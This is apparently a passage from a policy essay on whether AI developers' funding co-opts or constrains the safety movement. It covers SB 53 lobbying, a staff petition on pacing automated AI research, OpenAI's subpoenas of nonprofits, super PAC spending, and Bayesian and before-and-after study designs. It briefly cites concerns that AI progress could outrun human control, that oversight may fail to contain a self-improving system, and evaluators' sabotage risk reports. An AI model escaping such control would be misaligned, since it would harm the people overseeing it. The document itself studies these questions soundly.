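A company may support regulation out of self-interest. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks argued that the company wanted laws that would burden smaller competitors with paperwork. One of Wei's experts described a subtler motive. A large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it can avoid new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

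California's SB 53 fits the subtler version fairly well. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic, which first published a framework in 2023, was the only major developer to endorse the bill, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). But the main duties fall on large companies, so the law is a poor way to drive out small ones.

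Ease of compliance also does not explain OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI also had its own safety framework and could presumably have met most of the law's demands, but Zeff reported that it lobbied against the bill because it preferred uniform federal rules. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. On either account, two companies in a similar position responded differently to the same proposal.

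Anthropic's later proposals would constrain it more. In July it said that governments should be able to impose civil penalties on developers and "ultimately have a way to slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It already knew how such a power could affect it, because export controls had forced it to suspend two of its own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic had wanted only rules it could easily meet, it would have had little reason to ask for governments to have this power.

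But the same statement backed measures that would help Anthropic commercially. It called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Both would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. Anthropic also gives up very little by supporting a power to block models when no legislature is about to grant it. Still, Amodei promised in June to put substantial money behind a legislative proposal on testing, so the support is more than symbolic.

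The experts in Wei's study mostly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Companies using regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert dismissed that motive because developers had not yet succeeded commercially with AI, but Anthropic has since listed at around $1.5 trillion. That makes the motive more plausible now than in 2024.

Anthropic has funded a campaign for binding limits, but none of the company's proposals would impose the limit PauseAI US wants, which is to stop developers from building more powerful AI in general.

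### What developers' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

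The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, with support from somebody outside the companies, rather than a pause now.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of signatories at the three main developers. The staff totals are estimates from LinkedIn.

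| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the petition was not a staff revolt, and we can't tell how much stronger it would have been if the signatories' employers had stayed out of it.

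Nate Soares of MIRI called the petition "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He objected to its suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition was milder than the situation deserved, but argued that the mild wording had won more signatures from more important people.

Some signatories went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an international slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". The petition left out a ban, but his job didn't prevent him from discussing one in public.

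The petition may have made stronger demands more respectable. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to coordinate their pacing, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they wanted companies to act rather than just prepare. But the letter addressed companies, and an agreement among them to slow down would not be a binding limit because they could later change their minds.

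### Fighting critics instead of absorbing them

A company can also try to defeat its critics instead of absorbing them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission, and it asked about the nonprofits' communications concerning Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

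Kwon said that OpenAI had become suspicious because several groups opposed its restructuring at about the time Musk sued, and Encode had filed a brief supporting the lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working together. Kwon also said that the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence and that serving them through a sheriff was normal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon's account is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's questions about Musk, but a weaker one for its questions to Encode about the group's support for SB 53.

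The subpoenas were hard on very small organisations. Encode had three full-time staff, and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called the episode the most stressful period of his career, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, then the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Several nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

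Still, the subpoenas didn't silence their main targets. Calvin and Johnston publicised them, and Johnston was still commenting on the industry to Fortune in July 2026. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. OpenAI kept him and made him chief futurist a few months later.

The largest effort to defeat supporters of regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025. Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Its nonprofit arm urged Congress to override state AI laws (Common Dreams, *Watchdog's Online Tracker*). OpenAI itself gave nothing. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted to keep control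 of its political spending.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost his primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the attack seems to have helped the other side raise money. Public First Action collected $20 million in ten days that month, which its organisers attributed to a backlash. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, then dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million of his own money after OpenAI employees objected.

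When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. This comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it backed many people in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

OpenAI was publishing safety research and funding outside research when it sent the subpoenas. A company can support researchers while fighting campaigners, so its grants are weak evidence of how it will treat people who want AI laws.

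### Moderate and radical budgets

The available figures suggest a very large spending gap between groups that want a halt and groups that want regulation. The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they show only its rough scale.

| Group | Aim | Known money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | International pause | $440,000 projected annual budget | *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* |
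| GovAI | Research on AI governance | $3 million from one grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Public First Action | Stronger AI laws | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 | Axios |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | $140 million in early commitments | NDTV Profit |

The gap has probably widened, because Elmore's projected budget was about the same as the previous year's, while Public First Action was still new in February 2026. But this doesn't show that the moderates drew money away from the radicals. Much of Public First Action's money came from people who were alarmed by Leading the Future and might otherwise have given nothing to either cause.

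Haines compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations over 14 years. Nobody seems to have assembled a similar record for AI safety. It would need to include each group's yearly income by donor and, ideally, the applications that funders rejected, which they rarely publish. Gifts from individual employees are even harder to trace unless they go to political committees that must name their donors.

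Some of the demand for binding limits doesn't depend on this money. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centre construction. Residents were often worried about electricity bills rather than extinction, and developers could not drop these limits by rewriting their own policies.

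## Which observations would tell co-optation from constraint

An observation helps tell co-optation from constraint only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Large AI developers employ safety researchers, publish their papers and adopt precautions that cost little. We would expect this if insiders restrain developers, but also if developers absorb their critics, since they have to give those critics work. Counting staff or papers therefore can't settle the argument.

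### The net effect

Each side also tends to count only half of what developers' money does. The full quantity is a difference:

net effect = restraint gained − pressure lost

Restraint gained is the change funded work makes to developers' decisions. Pressure lost is the change outsiders would have brought about if the same people and money had not moved inside. Comparing the two requires a common unit, such as days of delay to a dangerous model.

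Co-optation and constraint can both be large at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's safety staff win 60 days of delay in a year. If they would otherwise have spent the year campaigning and helped to pass a law that imposed 100 days, their net effect is −40 days. But if most of them would otherwise have joined ordinary software companies, the lost pressure might amount to only 20 days, and the net effect is +40. Nothing that happens inside the company distinguishes these two cases. In Gamson's terms, a team could win a full response from its employer while the wider movement lost more than the team gained.

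The two quantities also affect each other. Feminists at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and researchers at OpenAI both got more from their employers when outsiders were also pressing those employers. If hiring weakens the outsiders, it may eventually weaken the insiders too, so a forecast based on this year's restraint could be too high.

### Seven observations

Nobody can observe the pressure lost, because it depends on what people would have done without industry funding. The observations in the table are indirect evidence, and most concern the restraint gained.

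| Observation | If developers mostly absorb critics | If funded work mostly restrains developers |
|---|---|---|
| Costly decisions | Precautions stop where they would cost sales or time | Some precautions cost the company sales, staff or its lead |
| Adverse findings | Damaging results come out late, softened or without the evidence | Damaging results come out in full |
| Careers and budgets after criticism | Critics lose jobs, projects or computing power | Critics do about as well as similar colleagues |
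| Groups' positions before and after funding | Groups ask for less once the money arrives | Groups keep asking for the same things |
| Support for binding limits | The company and its grantees avoid or dilute strict laws | They back laws that the company does not already meet |
| Powers the company cannot withdraw | The company can cancel every concession | Some outsiders gain lasting rights |
| Timing | The company acts after a scandal | The company acts on internal warnings before the public knows |

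To measure what a company gave up in a decision, outsiders need to know what it would otherwise have done. When Jan Leike attacked OpenAI's priorities in May 2024, its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Any developer might write that, so only actual delays count as evidence. A company can also fake a delay by postponing a model that was already late. A developer could rule this out by giving an outside evaluator a sealed copy of its training and release schedule to compare later with what happened.

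Judging the timing requires knowing when staff gave the warning, when the company acted, and when outsiders began to press. A company can be vague about when it acted. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the company had started the process behind METR's acceleration study "earlier in the year". That is good evidence of early action if he meant the spring, but much weaker evidence if he meant the weeks after July's break-in at Hugging Face. Dated letters would show when the process started. But managers sometimes act early because they see a scandal coming, and then outsiders deserve part of the credit.

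For adverse findings, the useful measure is how much of the evidence reaches the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The acceleration study would score much worse because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic cut a great deal from the roughly 100-page report that METR submitted.

A developer can appear more open than it is by requiring its approval before an outside report is published. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which judged the model low-risk. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming report.

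A developer may also tolerate findings that embarrass it without threatening a product. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, so the finding gave nobody a reason to withdraw the model. A good measure would weight each finding by how much acting on it would cost the company.

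Researchers could follow critics for two years alongside colleagues of similar rank who had not spoken out, and compare their promotions, dismissals and access to computing power. This matters because a company can protect one famous critic while quietly holding back the others, or enforce a general rule only against people who cause it trouble.

A developer can also adopt a critic's proposals and dismiss the critic. In a statement on X, OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the letter from its three dismissed researchers, KJZZ reported. A study that tracked only recommendations would count this as a success, so it should also track whether the researchers' projects continue. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a commentator who considered the three central to the pacing petition, the Hugging Face investigation and the push for a common standard on monitoring.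 If that work stalls, the company's agreement is weak evidence of constraint.

A group that takes developers' money may keep its demands on its website but stop pressing them, so researchers should record how often it presses them and with whom. A company can easily fake support for binding limits by endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing, or by letting its trade association oppose the bill for it. Spending money to help pass a bill in a close vote is much better evidence of support if the bill would impose duties the company does not yet meet.

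A company still holds a power if its chief executive could take it back tomorrow and nobody outside could stop or punish the change. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, it said that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called this a word game, arguing that "will not" would be more accurate. A company can hide that it still holds a power by giving it to a board whose members it appoints, or by signing a contract that expires before the next model.

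### How much one observation should count

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to weigh evidence about a single case, such as why one country reformed its taxes. The researcher imagines that one explanation is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be, then does the same for its rival. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

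likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if constraint ÷ probability of the observation if co-optation

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Here "constraint" can mean a positive net effect and "co-optation" a negative one. A large safety team is roughly as likely under either (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so observing one barely changes the odds between them.

As an example, consider an imaginary developer, with invented numbers throughout. The odds start even, at 1 to 1. Then three things happen.

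| Observation | Probability if constraint | Probability if co-optation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delays a release by three months after safety staff object | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It publishes an evaluator's damaging report in full | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| It dismisses two safety researchers who had criticised it | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |

The odds become 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1.5, or a 60% chance that constraint is the better description.

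That calculation treats the observations as independent. Suppose instead that the delay and the report both happened because the evaluator found a serious fault, and the company couldn't easily explain a three-month delay without publishing the finding. Once it had announced the delay, publication was likely on either view, say 90% if constraint and 75% if co-optation. The ratio for the report falls from 2 to 1.2, and the odds of constraint become 1 × 3 × 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.9, or a probability of 47%, so the same three facts now slightly favour co-optation.

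Shared causes are a serious problem for the evidence from autumn 2026. OpenAI's September pause, both companies' promises to evaluators and the White House accord all followed the same summer of incidents and public alarm. Treating each as a separate sign of constraint counts the same outside pressure several times.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend comparing specific rival explanations instead of testing one explanation against its negation. In AI safety, the comparison should include a third explanation, that outside pressure drives developers' decisions and funded researchers make little difference either way. A pause after a scandal fits this explanation at least as well as it fits constraint.

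A statement counts here as evidence only that somebody made it. Dario Amodei might have given the same estimate of what holding back Mythos cost Anthropic under either co-optation or constraint, so his statement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The dates on which customers got the model are better evidence.

On their decibel scale, strong evidence for one explanation over another has a ratio of about 1,000. Reaching that ratio would take seven independent observations with a ratio of 3 each. By that standard, the invented example provides almost no evidence, and most real episodes are no clearer.

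Fairfield and Charman accept that the probabilities used in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends the approach against scholars who doubted that it was worth the effort. Here, it is mainly useful for locating a disagreement. Karnofsky and Habryka agree that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but they disagree about how likely a sincerely cautious company was to do that, and each could state that probability as a number.

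### Predictions already on record

In early 2026 one proponent of the capacity definition of capture made three predictions. If the worry about capture is right, then within five years:

- donations derived from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits
- organisations that have recommended binding constraints on developers will grow more slowly than the field as a whole
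- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR secures substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry

The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half the funding came from outside the industry and organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The writer called these directional hypotheses rather than clean tests, and had no figures for current funding.

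A list kept by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, provides a rough baseline. The 13 funders listed gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving, and the projected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. These totals count some money twice because funders give to each other.

If all other funding stayed at $1.85 billion, donors with Anthropic shares would pass 40% by giving about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $300 billion in promised Anthropic shares. The prediction could easily come true even if no donor influenced anyone. People who think insiders restrain developers would also expect worried employees to donate to safety groups, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The 40% share measures dependence, which matters under the capacity definition, but it doesn't show whether a developer decides anything differently.

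The prediction also leaves out other companies. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. Manifund's list projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. If 35% of the field's money came from Anthropic shares and 35% from OpenAI's foundation, the prediction would fail even though developers' wealth paid for 70% of the field. The thresholds can also overlap, since a split of 45% from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry would satisfy both the prediction and the funding half of its refutation.

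The prediction about slow growth has a different weakness. By Manifund's figures, the field's funding more than triples in a single year, so a campaign group that doubled its budget would count as held back, even if it lacked the staff to spend more or donors sincerely doubted that protests work.

The prediction about METR is nearly impossible to falsify. It makes an exception for growth funded from outside the industry, and nearly all of METR's growth must be funded that way because METR refuses money from developers and gifts from their employees.

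The best test is the last part of the refutation, whether somebody's findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic, because it is the only test that concerns what the company has to do. We would still need evidence that the findings caused the constraints, since governments act for other reasons too. It is too early to judge any of the predictions because most of the Anthropic money has yet to arrive.

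### A before-and-after comparison of groups

A better test would follow the same groups over time. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) did this for large American companies and the nonprofits their foundations support. It matched the foundations' grants with the comments organisations sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016.

In the year after a company gave it a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. This estimate compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself at other times, so a lasting shared interest can't explain the increase. Grantees' comments were also closer in wording to the company's than other groups' comments were. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

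Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Grantees may change what they write in exchange for money, or companies may give to groups that already agree with them just when a rule is being considered. As a possible example of the first, they cite a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to a children's dentistry association, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay but called the evidence "unclear" after the gift. Even if the second explanation is right, a regulator that doesn't know who paid will mistake subsidised agreement for independent support.

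For AI safety, researchers could match groups that receive developer-linked money with groups of similar size, age and subject that don't, ideally ones that applied and narrowly missed out. People who didn't know which groups had received money would read two years of each group's testimony, comments on bills and published recommendations from before the grant, and two years from after it. They would mark each statement that called for binding limits. The estimate is:

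effect of funding = change among funded groups − change among comparison groups

In a made-up example, the share of such statements falls from 50% to 40% among funded groups but rises from 50% to 55% among the others because everyone has become more worried. The estimated effect of funding is −15 percentage points. Looking only at the funded groups would give −10.

The release of Anthropic shares in spring 2027 makes this study unusually practical. Many potential donors will become able to give at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to any group's opinions, and researchers can record those opinions now. Epoch AI already lists the month and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, and the study would need similar lists from every other group.

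Such a study would have two main limits. It could detect only large changes, because there may be only a few dozen suitable groups. Also, Bertrand and colleagues could not trace gifts made directly by companies or their executives, and personal gifts may be most of the money in AI safety. Researchers should also count the total number of statements, because a group that stops talking about developers has changed even if its remaining statements haven't.

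### A register of recommendations

The second study would record what evaluators ask developers to do and what happens next. METR has produced a small version of this record. In 2025 OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download and modify, and tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but METR's table adds up to eight.

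Those totals are little evidence of constraint, because OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR marked six recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five, such as correcting a biology test. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable of causing harm. It said it had thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them. This recommendation was probably the hardest for the company to grant, because published thresholds would have let outsiders object to a release.

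A register would need to record each recommendation before the developer replied, along with the date and the evaluator's estimate of how much compliance would burden the developer. The entry would later include the developer's answer and, six months after that, the evaluator's verdict on what had changed. The estimate matters because a company could otherwise score well by accepting many trivial requests. An independent body could keep sensitive entries confidential and publish only the totals.

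Developers' contracts would have to allow such a register. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between a draft of OpenAI's research paper and the published version, because it considers drafts confidential. A register would need to record such differences. Anthropic's practice has been more helpful. METR has published reviews of two successive versions of the company's sabotage report (METR (2026) dates them 11 February and 3 March). It has also published both its original and its updated review of the February risk report, and advised readers to rely on the original, which judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

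A trial could use the ten reviews and evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work that METR's *Updates* lists between October 2025 and early November 2026. The main danger is that evaluators would start to recommend whatever companies were likely to accept. A second evaluator could check for this by reading the same evidence and writing its own recommendations.

### Scoring the episodes

The table rates how strongly each episode so far involving developers and their funders favours one view over the other. "Weak" means the episode is up to three times as likely under one view as under the other, and "moderate" means three to ten times. These are rough judgements, and no episode seems to deserve a ratio above ten. Several episodes share a cause, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the same evidence twice. No episode includes a record of a funded group's positions before and after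 funding.

| Episode | Observation | Favours | Strength | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Careers | Co-optation | Moderate | The two sides dispute how she left |
| Open Philanthropy and a pause, 2023 | Binding limits | Co-optation | Weak | A donor with no shares might also have refused |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Budgets | Co-optation | Moderate | Other teams took over some of the work |
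| OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | Careers | Co-optation | Moderate | OpenAI dropped them once they became public |
| FrontierMath funding, 2024 | Adverse findings | Co-optation | Weak | No sign that OpenAI changed the results |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Timing | Constraint | Moderate | The delay lasted about a week |
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | Binding limits | Neither | None | Open conflict fits neither view well |
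| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, 2026 | Powers | Co-optation | Weak | Safety staff led the change |
| Mythos held back, 2026 | Costly decisions | Constraint | Moderate | Amodei himself estimated the cost |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, 2026 | Binding limits | Constraint | Moderate | Some of the laws Anthropic wants would help it |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Timing | Neither | None | Both followed serious incidents |
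| Evan Hubinger's warning, 2026 | Careers | Constraint | Weak | He defended the company's conduct |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Costly decisions | Constraint | Weak | Public alarm was at its height |
| OpenAI's three dismissals, 2026 | Careers | Co-optation | Weak | OpenAI's evidence is secret |
| METR's access at Anthropic, 2026 | Powers | Constraint | Weak | Anthropic can end it |
| METR on Anthropic's August report, 2026 | Adverse findings | Constraint | Moderate | Much of the evidence is secret |
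| Apollo's terms at OpenAI, 2026 | Adverse findings | Co-optation | Weak | It is a four-month pilot |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Costly decisions | Constraint | Weak | No outsider saw the original schedule |
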